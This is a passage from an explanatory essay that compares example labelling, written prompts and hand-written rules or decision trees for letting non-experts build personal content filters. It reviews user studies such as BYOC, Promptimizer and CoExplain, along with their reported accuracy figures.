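A single label can also have wide effects. If the creator had mistakenly marked "I grew up in Texas" for removal, the probability of removal for every harmless comment about Texas would have risen to 0.70 instead of falling to 0.30. Correcting that case in a concept model would have affected only that comment. It therefore helps if people can undo their labels. Amershi and colleagues found that people using CueFlik, an image classification tool, built better models in the same amount of time when they could remove labels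 and go back to earlier versions. One participant compared working without these functions to typing without a backspace key.

A labelling tool could also show which labels matter most. The simplest way is to leave out one label, refit the filter and see what changes. If the creator leaves out her Keep label on "I grew up in Texas", the probability for similar comments rises from 0.29 to 0.48, so that label has a lot of influence. This tells her which comment to reconsider, but she still has to guess what the filter learned from it, although some newer models try to infer a labeller's policy from the labels. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) presents BrainCel, a spreadsheet tool that gives users more information. It marks the rows used for training, colours each row by the model's confidence and draws a network to explain the model.

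Other researchers let people mark the features that matter. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people could respond however they liked to paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations. Their roughly 500 pieces of feedback included new features and changes to the weights. A later tool displayed adjustable bar charts of how strongly the classifier associated each word with each topic. Users could change the bars if, for example, it linked "job" more to news than to résumés. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into difficulties. They had thousands of words to choose from, and changing one word altered predictions for items that seemed unrelated. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports better results with a prototype that explained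 each prediction and let the user explain corrections back. It increased participants' understanding by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently as a traditional system.

*Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016) proposes that people add a feature only when the existing ones cannot fit the labels. Suppose a filter's only feature is whether a comment mentions Texas. "You're a moron" and "Nice video" then have identical vectors, so no classifier can remove one and keep the other. This conflict shows that a feature is missing, so the filter's creator adds "insult". Meek and colleagues showed that the extra labelling this requires has a limit, but they assumed an ideal teacher who knows everything about the learner and never mislabels a case. A real user would have to work out whether the conflict came from a missing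 feature or a wrong label. She would also have to name the missing feature, although labelling was supposed to spare her that work.

### How untrained people teach by example

In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 online workers train an object recogniser with their phones. Six had never heard of machine learning, 45 had heard of it but did not know what it does, and only one reported extensive knowledge. Each person chose three similar objects, such as jars of spice, and took 30 photos of each. They tested the recogniser on 15 new photos, then retrained it from scratch and tested it again. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work anywhere, at any time and for anyone, and promised a bonus for a robust one.

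Of the 100 participants, 77 sensibly varied their training photos in some way, but only 11 varied all four of the things the researchers looked for: the object's size in the frame, the viewpoint, the background and the lighting. The other 23 varied none of these, and five of them explained that consistency was important. Forty-seven people varied the photos of some objects but not others, so the model could have learned to tell objects apart by angle or background. Many of those who deliberately showed the labels on the packets assumed that the model would read them. One participant suspected that the model had confused the curry with the cumin because the black stove behind the curry looked like the cumin's black cap. This is the Texas problem again, and the participant could only guess at it from the outputs.

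People were less careful when they tested their recognisers. Thirty did not vary their test photos, and only six varied the lighting. The 22 people who said they would change nothing in a second round had an average F1 of 0.98 on their own test photos, but some of these scores may be high only because the tests were easy. Across all 100 people, the average F1 was 0.746 after the first round and 0.749 after the second. Hong and colleagues could not compare the recognisers on a common test because everyone had chosen different objects. The scores therefore do not show how good the recognisers were, but they suggest that a second attempt did little to help people find their mistakes.

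The creator doesn't have to produce her own examples, and active learning would choose many of them for her. But she still has to test the filter. If she tests it only on comments from the video she used for labelling, she could miss the Texas mistake just as these participants could miss a problem with the lighting.

### When the labeller's criteria change

Labels can also be inconsistent because the labeller changes her mind. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this change in a person's idea of a category "concept evolution". (Their "concept" is the whole category being labelled, such as spam, rather than one factor in a decision.) In a talk about this work, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks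 apart, and gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average.

Some of these changes were probably slips, but slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, the changes were lopsided enough to suggest that their standards had moved. With fewer changes, it isn't always possible to distinguish slips from a shift in standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators kept 61 and 67 of their 80 labels when items reappeared without warning. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to tell.

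Suppose the creator decides after 40 labels that sneers no longer bother her. The classifier gives her old removals as much weight as her new decisions, so the filter won't match her new view until she adds enough new labels or finds and reverses the old ones. Kulesza and colleagues' structured labelling makes the old labels easier to find. A person who labels pages as being about cats or not can sort the pages within each label into named groups, such as "lions" or "cat poster", and later move a whole group to the other label. One version of the tool recommended groups and displayed similar items. With structured labelling, people revised significantly more labels and labelled more consistently, and they preferred it to the traditional method. The creator could group the sneers and move them from Remove to Keep in one step.

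A named group of examples is close to a concept. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) goes further and starts from a revised definition. The system relabels the old cases that are clear under the new definition, and people label only a selection of the ambiguous ones. This requires someone to write down the definition, which a set of labels doesn't contain.

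### Turning labels into written descriptions

*BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"; Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) uses labelling to help people write such a definition. The user states the classifier's purpose and can draft a short description of each category. For each training example, a language model generates questions about points that the descriptions leave open, and the user answers them. The model then predicts a label and gives a reason, the user corrects them if necessary, and the model rewrites the descriptions. In one example from the paper, an email from a doctor prompts a question about whether health emails are important, and the user explains that all her appointments are. The finished classifier uses only the purpose, the category names and the descriptions, all of which the user can read and edit.

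Bohra and colleagues tested this with 30 people who wanted to separate important emails from unimportant ones. Each person labelled ten emails for training and answered three questions about each one. The researchers then tested the classifiers on ten other emails per person.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
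| Plus labelled examples | 74.7% |
| Plus the user's explanations of the labels | 74.7% |
| Plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| BYOC's descriptions instead of the examples | 90.0% |

Only 36% of the emails in the study were important, so a classifier that called every email unimportant would have scored about 64%. Descriptions that people wrote unaided scored barely higher. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same labels, explanations and answers, and condensing these into descriptions raised accuracy by 13 points. Users could edit the final descriptions, which may explain part of the gain. They also labelled the test emails after answering the questions, so the questions may have influenced their labels as well as the classifier.

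Participants said that the questions reminded them of kinds of email they had forgotten. This supports the idea that labelling helps people find out what they want, but BYOC ultimately produces a prompt. Ten emails will also miss rare cases. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 applied them, so newer models might do much better, but a stronger model does not guarantee better descriptions. When Bohra and colleagues sorted research abstracts by topic, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.2% if GPT-4 wrote the descriptions as well as applying them, because it made them longer and fitted them too closely to the training examples.

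Later projects also turn judgments about cases into written criteria. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), when human raters misjudge an image, the person who owns the definition clarifies what they meant, and a language model revises the wording. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts began with a coarse label and ended up with nine yes-or-no questions. They had disagreed about sentences such as "We are deploying more police officers in the city", which one expert read as being about security, another about well-being and a third about tourism and revenue. They agreed to count only what a sentence states explicitly.

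Users can change a clause in a written definition, which they can't do with labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a text that three language models counted as a demonstration under a definition requiring three participants. All three models excluded it under a definition requiring 50, and cited that minimum. But the models were less reliable with two definitions of assassination, only one of which required the attack to succeed. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, yet the models failed to include between 4.5% and 9.6% of such texts under the looser definition.

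## The case for written prompts

A language model can apply a written definition straight away, so the video creator doesn't have to label dozens of comments or learn what a weight is. Her prompt bans insults to her or another commenter but allows even rude criticism of politicians or of her arguments. She could give a human moderator the same instructions.

Her two sentences also cover comments she could not have listed in advance. The keyword rule missed "Go back to primary school" because the comment contains none of the forbidden words, but a language model can recognise it as an insult. Exceptions are easy to add too. She can write "A joke can excuse an insult but never a threat" in the prompt, whereas her weighted sum needed two concepts multiplied together to do the same.

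OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two models for sorting content by a written policy, gives another argument against labels. People choose labels according to a policy, but a conventional classifier is never given that policy and has to infer it from the labeled examples. A prompt can give the model the policy directly.

People can also share text and argue about it. Meta lets Threads users repost someone else's feed request to try out that person's preferences. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, 2025) proposes that groups draft a policy for a language model together and test each draft as they go, because contributors to such policies often cannot check whether the outcome matches their intentions.

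### How a prompt classifier works

A language model continues the text it is given. A prompt classifier combines fixed instructions from the tool's developer, the user's description, perhaps a few labelled examples, and the comment into a text that the model should continue with a verdict. The program keeps or removes the comment based on that verdict, then repeats the process for the next one. The model doesn't change, so an edit to the description takes effect without retraining.

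*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a more elaborate version for social media users. The prompt has an overall description, lists of what to catch and what not to catch, and four labelled examples. The model receives comments in batches of five. It classifies each batch five times, with the comments in a random order each time, and the majority verdict is used.

Suppose the model would remove a certain comment in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least three of the five favour removal is

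0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

Voting therefore makes the filter more consistent, which matters because people get frustrated when the same comment gets different verdicts. But it also makes errors more consistent. If the model wrongly removes a sneer in 80% of single runs, the vote removes it 94% of the time. A three-to-two split is still useful because it marks a comment the user may want to check.

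### What the text leaves open

Part of the decision logic isn't in the creator's prompt. The prompt doesn't specify whether a sneer counts as an insult, or what to do with "You're as big a moron as the senator", which insults both a commenter and a politician. The filter will classify both kinds of comment, but she can't see which interpretation of her prompt led to each result.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification. The prompt omits an essential requirement, so several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Careful writers can underspecify too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. A human moderator who knew the creator could fill many of the gaps, or ask her.

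To see how language models fill in requirements that a prompt leaves out, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so every requirement was sometimes present and sometimes missing. They tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

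Leaving out a requirement reduced the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average. Still, in 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather. The creator's unstated wishes are probably more like these conditional requirements, because they concern exceptions and personal tastes.

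The rest of the prompt also affects how a model handles an unstated requirement. Success rates on unstated requirements varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice that for stated ones. So if the creator adds a sentence about spam, her filter could start treating sneers differently, even though neither version of the prompt mentions sneers.

A new version of the model can have the same effect even if she hasn't changed the prompt. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write easily skimmed text between its May and August 2024 versions. Across all the updates that Yang and colleagues tested, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones.

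Models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt tried to state them all. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but GPT-4o also missed harmless ones, such as using analogies and examples. Fiannaca and Kulkarni (2023) observed that prompts also become difficult for people to read, understand and edit as they grow more complex. People who write prompts don't always know which requirements they need to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt didn't state them.

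Yang and colleagues think underspecification matters less to ordinary users than to developers, because an ordinary user usually needs one good answer, while a developer's prompt has to work in many situations. But a comment filter has to work on every comment that arrives, so the creator has the same problem as a developer but lacks the tools to test the prompt.

### How untrained people write prompts

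In the best-known early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), ten people tried to build an instructional chatbot on GPT-3 using only written instructions. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with Qian Yang, one of the researchers. The participants tried ideas as they came up, but struggled to make "robust, systematic progress".

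They also wrote to the model politely, as if to a person, and avoided repeating an instruction even after the researchers told them that repetition helped. That part of the study is now mostly out of date, since repeating "be succinct" three times was a trick for GPT-3. The lack of systematic testing has less to do with the model, since a user who tries three inputs and likes the answers can make the same mistake with any model.

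Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether training helps people write prompts. They showed 30 people with little or no background in language technology small games and specialised chatbots in use, then had them write prompts to reproduce these. Each prompt's score was the average of two marks, one for how completely and correctly it stated the requirements and one for what GPT-4o produced from it.

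Half the participants watched a 20-minute tutorial on standard techniques, such as giving the model a persona, and then practised with ChatGPT. The other half practised only how to state requirements, for a Tetris game and an email proofreader. A tutor chatbot gave them a hint if they left out a requirement. If a requirement for the game was vague, the system could deliberately misinterpret it when building the game. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" could produce a Tetris game in which pieces move upwards.

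| | Score before training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt tutorial | 24.8% | 0.7 points |
| Practice in stating requirements | 21.9% | 19.1 points |

After practising stating requirements, people left out an average of 3.2, down from 5.6. They stated slightly more of them wrongly (0.7, up from 0.5). Omissions correlated with worse output (−0.49), while wrong statements barely correlated with output quality (0.05). GPT-4o could often correct a wrong requirement, but when one was missing it had nothing to correct.

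Participants could also revise one prompt after seeing what ChatGPT did with it. Of the 15 who had taken the standard tutorial, five changed nothing and eight changed only things like wording and grammar. In the other group, eight of 15 meaningfully changed the requirements.

The training closely resembled the test, which favoured the group that practised stating requirements, and even that group averaged only 41%. The task also differed from the creator's, since participants had to work out someone else's requirements from examples. The creator only has to state her own requirements, but she has no finished filter to copy them from.

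### What stronger models fix

Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts through o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. Output scores rose by 9.7%, but the benefit of the training also grew, to 23 points compared with 2 for the standard tutorial. The newer model followed the prompts more fully, so the most detailed prompts gained the most.

They also tried Prompt Maker, a tool that rewrites prompts automatically. With its help, the tutorial group's gain reached 7.3 points, still far below 19.1. The tool added common features, such as a message when a game ends in a tie, but in 51 opportunities it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. It could also override what people had written. When five participants asked for a lettered list, it gave four of them a numbered one.

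These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are probably much better at keeping track of 19 instructions, though in the 2026 study of definitions, models still failed to apply two definitions of assassination consistently. But if a two-sentence prompt doesn't mention how this creator feels about sneers, a more capable model can only make a better guess about what creators usually want. In Yang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini met 44.7% of unstated requirements, not much above the average of 41.1% for all three models. A model could ask her, but Ma and colleagues point out that questions about every vague instruction would soon become tedious. Better models therefore let her spend less effort on wording, but she still has to know what she wants and remember to mention it.

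### Helping users revise their prompts

When people in the earlier comparison of labels, rules and prompts wanted to correct a prompt's mistakes, they resorted to pasting in misclassified comments or writing instructions that resembled rules. Wang and colleagues designed Promptimizer to give users a more orderly way to revise prompts.

The user starts with a short description or a single example comment, which the tool turns into a fuller draft. She then labels 20 comments, chosen mainly because the model's five runs gave different results for them, and the tool revises the draft to fit her labels.

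Once the filter is in use and she has marked some mistakes, the model suggests a reason for each one. The tool groups similar reasons together, and the model proposes revisions for each group. A revision can only add or change an item in the prompt's lists of what to catch and what not to catch. The tool tests the revisions on comments she has labelled, then shows her how many mistakes each would fix and how many new ones it would cause. She can also pick a single mistake and explain what she meant, usually by editing the model's guess at her reason.

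Wang and colleagues compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, an automatic method that rewrites the prompt freely to fit the user's labels. Sixteen students each chose to find either hateful comments about politics or comments rich in food culture, and each labelled 200 comments. After three rounds of revision, all 16 preferred Promptimizer. They found its changes easier to understand and thought the filters had improved more, but found the work mentally demanding.

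The filters were about equally accurate, at 63.8% with Promptimizer and 63.0% with the automatic method. Neither figure is impressive, since the researchers had aimed for a sample in which nearly half the comments fitted the description. The published F1 scores, 0.756 and 0.749, can't be right. The table gives the Promptimizer filters an average precision of 0.717 and an average recall of 0.599, and F1 can't exceed the mean of the two, which is 0.658. Either the numbers or the column headings contain an error. The two methods are close in every column, though, so the finding of no clear difference probably still holds.

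Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may have overrated filters they had worked on. Users may also have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a plain count of errors would not show. The only evidence that users understood the revisions is their own ratings.

In a second study, ten YouTube creators used Puffin, a tool built on the same method, for three weeks. Their channels ranged from under 500 subscribers to over a million. They made 41 filters, 23 to catch unwanted comments and 18 to find useful ones, such as suggestions for new videos. One creator, who covers natural disasters, made a filter for political agendas and conspiracy theories. He considered it the first of its kind, since YouTube's own filters handle only common kinds of negative comment. While labelling, he also discovered that he had no clear preferences yet. Six of the ten creators wanted to keep using the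 tool, and most of the others had too few comments to need it.

Rewording a description could not fix every failure. One creator's filter for personal attacks caught two commenters who were insulting each other, because the model saw each comment without its thread. Readability also suffered. One creator found some descriptions too wordy, and another noticed how heavily they relied on "or", "and" and "not". The language model, a version of GPT-4, cost an estimated $20 to $30 per creator per week, so the researchers initially loaded only each channel's latest 1,000 comments.

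### Measuring what part of a prompt does

Promptimizer shows the creator what a proposed revision would change, but not how the model uses the words already in the prompt. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) study this by changing one concept in a prompt at a time and recording what happens to the output.

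An atomic concept edit adds a concept, removes one or replaces one with another. If a prompt for an image generator describes a man and his son playing frisbee in a park, an edit might remove the frisbee, add a time of day or replace the man with a woman. In the last case, "his son" also becomes "her son", because the edit changes the concept and not just the word. If x is the original prompt, a the edit and φ(x, a) the edited prompt, each trial gives

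y = f(M(φ(x, a)))

where M is the model under study and f is an automatic check that returns 1 if the output shows a chosen behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. In one task, for example, f checks whether an answer has fewer than 50 words.

After many trials, a language model summarises in ordinary language which kinds of edit produce the behaviour and which don't. Kalibhat and colleagues call this summary a constitution. To test it, they have a language model read the summary and predict y for each edit, without running M. They then use the wrong predictions to improve the summary. The test set contains roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score about 50%.

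| Behaviour and model | Accuracy with first summary | Accuracy with final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps answers short (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Gets maths problems wrong (GPT-5) | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| Gets maths problems wrong (o4-mini) | 55.4% | 69.5% |
| Draws images that don't match the prompt (Imagen 4) | 82.1% | 92.1% |

This is the counterfactual simulation test with a language model in place of the person, and it has the weakness described earlier, that the language model may not need the summary. A request for a brief answer tends to produce one, so the 94.7% may reflect little more than common sense. The maths results are harder to explain this way. Irrelevant variables made GPT-5 fail at simple problems but tended not to affect Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini, which nobody could have learned by reading the problems. When the summary guided the choice of edits, up to four edits made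 GPT-5 fail on 61.8% of problems, compared with 13.4% without the summary.

Kalibhat and colleagues did not study personal filters or untrained users. A simple version for the creator would run her prompt on 100 comments, change one concept, and run it again. With invented numbers, she might see this:

| Edit to her prompt | Comments removed before | Comments removed after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "or another commenter" | 30 | 21 |
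| Remove "even when it is rude" | 30 | 37 |
| Add "Sneers count as insults" | 30 | 30 |

The last row is the most interesting because it can reveal an interpretation that her text never mentioned. If no individual verdict has changed either, and the sample does contain sneers, the model was probably already treating them as insults. But testing six concepts one at a time takes 700 verdicts, including the original run, and testing every pair takes another 1,500. A tool would have to run these tests for her and repeat them whenever the model changed.

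Atomic edits therefore partly answer the objection that prompts hide the logic. They let the creator find out, in plain language, which factors matter and roughly how much. But the method still infers the logic from inputs and outputs, and Kalibhat and colleagues call it a black-box framework. Predictions based on the final summary for GPT-5 were wrong for one maths edit in four. If the creator's experiments show that rudeness counts for too much, she has no weight to lower and can only reword the prompt and measure again.

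### Systems that apply a written policy

Companies already use prompt classifiers on a large scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating, then change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI first developed the approach for its own use, and in some recent launches it used up to 16% of total computing power for this kind of check.

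OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model matched the correct labels on every policy for 46.3% of the items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal system. This measure is strict, since a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On an older public dataset, the larger model had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that works from the policy.

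Developers can read the reasoning the model gives for a verdict, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A forum owner who revises a policy based on that reasoning may be correcting a mistake the model never made.

The social media versions are much simpler to use. On Threads, a user writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about crime podcasts", and the feed changes for three days (MediaPost, *Threads Users Can Now Personalize Their Feed With AI Prompts*). These requests only name topics, so they are narrower than a policy.

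YouTube's custom feed accepts a fuller description. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* quotes the example "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes". The feed is private to the user's account, and YouTube offers it as an experiment in English in the United States. Users can edit the prompt later, but heise's *YouTube* reports that the feature works only with an active viewing history, because it also uses past habits. If a 40-minute lecture appears among the meditations, the user can't tell whether the prompt or their viewing history caused it.

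## The case for rules and decision trees

The video creator doesn't have to guess why her keyword rule removed a comment, because the computer executes exactly the text on her screen. The same comment gets the same result every time, and no company can change that result by updating a model.

She can also tell which comments an edit could affect. If she deletes *liar* from the rule, its result can change only for comments that contain "liar" but neither "idiot" nor "moron". She can search for these and read them all before she saves the edit, which she couldn't do with a prompt.

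A decision tree arranges rules as a series of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision. People seem to read short rules well. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed finance and risk professionals and AI researchers several short rules and equations for lending and fraud decisions, then asked how a given condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct. AI researchers preferred forms that award points, choosing them in 72% of assessments, compared with only 29% for finance and risk professionals.

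### What a rule adds to a concept

A concept names something that counts towards a decision, and a rule fixes how it settles the decision. "Threat: +0.9" and "Remove every threat" use the same concept, but a joke can outweigh the threat in the first and nothing can outweigh it in the second. One model can contain both if its rules refer to concept scores instead of keywords. Suppose the creator treats a concept as present when its score is 0.5 or more, and writes:

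1. If the comment is a threat, remove it.
2. Otherwise, if it is not an insult, keep it.
3. If it is an insult, keep it if it is also a joke, and remove it if not.

The goldfish comment has a low threat score and high insult and joke scores, so it reaches the third line and stays up. The first line removes a joking threat before the joke score is checked.

But these rules ignore near misses. A comment that scores 0.49 for threat, 0.49 for insult and nothing for joke narrowly passes both tests and stays. Her original weighted sum would give it 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.49 ≈ 0.74 and remove it. Rules work well when one factor should override the rest, but a sum is better for factors that build up.

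*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that learns logical rules over concepts. People can read the entire rulebook, add their own rules, or change a concept's role in an existing rule. However, a learned component selects the rule for each case, so a reader can't tell from the rulebook alone which rule the model will use.

### How CoExplain translates between trees and networks

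A user who writes rules by hand can't use patterns in the data that she hasn't noticed. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, an explainable AI (XAI) tool that lets a person and a neural network work on the same decision tree.

CoExplain uses distillation to display a network as a tree. It runs the network on many cases and fits a tree to the network's answers rather than to the correct answers. The tree only approximates the network, but in Chen and colleagues' user study the two agreed on about 97% of cases.

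The opposite translation starts from a tree that the user has written. One of the tasks in the study was to sort houses into high and low prices using attributes such as living area and grade, a rating of construction quality from 4 to 13. A small tree for this task, with invented thresholds, might be:

- Is the grade above 9? If yes, the price is high.
- If no, is the living area above 2,500 square feet? If yes, the price is high. If no, it is low.

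Suppose the user decides that 2,500 square feet is too generous for a house of ordinary quality and raises the threshold to 2,800.

| House | Grade | Living area (sq ft) | Verdict at 2,500 | Verdict at 2,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2,000 | High | High |
| B | 8 | 2,700 | High | Low |
| C | 8 | 3,000 | High | High |
| D | 7 | 1,800 | Low | Low |

Only house B's verdict changes. The edit cannot affect any house with a grade above 9, or any house outside the range between the old and new thresholds. If the user had lowered the weight on living area in a weighted sum, every house's total would have changed, and she would have had to recalculate them all to see which verdicts were different.

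CoExplain turns this tree into a network by giving each question a pair of neurons, the simple units that make up a network. One outputs 1 if the answer is yes, and the other outputs 1 if it is no. When a path through the tree depends on two answers, p and q, the next layer combines them:

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

The result is 1 only if both answers are 1. When several paths end in the same verdict, the last layer adds them up and caps the total at 1. For house B at the original threshold, this gives

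high = min(1, 0 + max(0, 1 + 1 − 1)) = 1

low = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0

The first 0 in the "high" line is the path for houses with a grade above 9. At 2,800, the answer to the question about living area becomes no, and the two results swap.

Unlike the written tree, the network can learn from data through many small adjustments. To make this possible, CoExplain replaces each abrupt switch between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve, so the network no longer matches the tree exactly near a threshold. The user can then ask for help with thresholds or structure. For thresholds, CoExplain adjusts only the numbers in the questions, so 2,500 might become 2,640 while the questions stay in the same order. The user can also lock a number she is sure of. For structure, CoExplain retrains the whole network, including spare neurons that previously had no effect, and distils a new tree from it, which may contain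 different questions.

Structural changes could easily replace the user's logic with the network's. CoExplain discourages this by training the network to minimise

error on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's verdicts + λ₂ × edit distance

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes that would turn the new tree into the user's. Training cannot directly adjust a network to reduce a count, so a second model learns to estimate the count from the network's internal numbers. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. CoExplain then shows its proposed tree beside the user's and lists the changes, and the user can accept all or some of them.

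One participant in the study began with rules for predicting income that were 66.0% accurate. CoExplain made four changes that raised accuracy to 71.8%. The participant accepted them and made further edits that lowered accuracy to 68.6%. After two more rounds of suggestions, the final tree reached 73.8%.

### A user's own logic against accuracy

Chen and colleagues based this design on a preliminary study with 14 people from a university, who built trees by hand to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each participant received a guideline tree as background knowledge and could see how accurate their own tree was. The guideline trees were more accurate, but most participants preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One found that the more she concentrated on accuracy, the less she used logic. Another ignored the guideline tree because it made no sense to them.

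Participants often knew which factors they wanted to use but not which cutoff values to set. One wondered at what age someone without a degree might have a high income, and another wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was. They tried one number after another near their first guess, and many still could not reach an accuracy they were happy with. One participant abandoned her rules after four rounds and started again.

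The main experiment had 43 participants in three groups. Fifteen could only read a tree distilled from the AI, 14 wrote and edited a tree by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. Participants went through 20 cases in each of the three tasks. For each case, they predicted the AI's verdict first without seeing the tree and then with it, and were then shown the AI's verdict and the correct answer. The two editing groups could revise their rules as they went.

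The researchers also deliberately created a conflict between the participants' background knowledge and the AI. They split the houses at 50 years old and the people in the other two datasets by gender. They derived the guideline tree from one part of each dataset and trained the original AI on the other.

| | Read-only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI with the tree in view: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
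| Predicted the AI with the tree in view: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the AI with the tree in view: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the kind of data that trained it | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | None | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures are averages over all three tasks. Editing by hand lowered the AI's accuracy by 19 percentage points on data like its training data, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. On data that matched the guideline, both editing groups had more accurate models than the read-only group, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. How much accuracy people lose by following their own logic therefore depends on whether that logic fits the cases the model will be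 used on.

The trade-off is different for the creator. Her own judgment decides which comments her filter should remove, so she can't be wrong about this in the way a pricing rule can be wrong about a house's price. Her rules can still fail to express her judgment, as her keyword rule does when it removes "You're no liar". Help with thresholds or structure could make her rules match more closely the labels she has given to comments.

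Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. Many valued the help, especially with medical thresholds they knew nothing about, but some of this agreement may have been deference. One participant did not insist on their own structure because they assumed the AI would produce a better one. Others resisted, including a participant working on house prices who objected that CoExplain had dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from the tree.

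### Why the editors predicted so well

People in the editing groups predicted the decisions of models they had partly written. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group predicted the decisions of an unfamiliar model that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of writing rules from the benefit of having a tree that already matches one's own ideas. To separate them, the researchers could have given the read-only group trees written by other participants. The result is encouraging for the creator, who would be writing her own filter, but it is weaker evidence that editing would help her understand a filter somebody else had built.

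The read-only group's results on house prices also weaken the case for rules, because they suggest that people don't always trace a decision even when they can. These participants predicted the AI's output correctly 61.6% of the time without the tree and 61.9% with it. The trees in this task matched the network on about 97% of cases, so anyone who followed one question by question should have scored far higher. All participants had completed a short screening exercise on reading such trees. Some probably relied on their own sense of what a house is worth, since one complained that extra bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high".

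People can predict a model's output well without knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes 23 people who predicted an AI's output correctly at least 80% of the time. Only 12 could state its rule correctly, while nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The study used abstract time series, which are harder to put into words than house prices.

The 14 people who edited by hand appear to be the 14 from the preliminary study. Both groups are labelled E1 to E14, and Chen and colleagues analysed the first group's predictions as part of the main experiment. If so, the preliminary study is not separate evidence, and the assignment to groups may not have been fully random. All 43 participants came from one university and were between 19 and 30 years old. The tasks had only four or five attributes and two possible verdicts, and the researchers limited the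 trees to four levels to keep them manageable.

In a simulation of the heart disease task, the AI needed 148 labels to match the models that people had made with CoExplain. Labelling that many cases would take a person about 16 minutes, at 6.6 seconds per label. But this comparison favours rules, because the simulated labels came from the guideline tree, which CoExplain's users could read and the labelling method had to infer from examples.

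### Why keyword rules struggle with open text

Data about a house include its grade and floor area, but a comment is only a string of words, and no list of words neatly matches "insult". In Wang and colleagues' comparison, people understood the mistakes of keyword rules best but often could not fix them, because the rules ignored context. A participant in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) pointed out that the same sentence can be body shaming in one context and a compliment in another.

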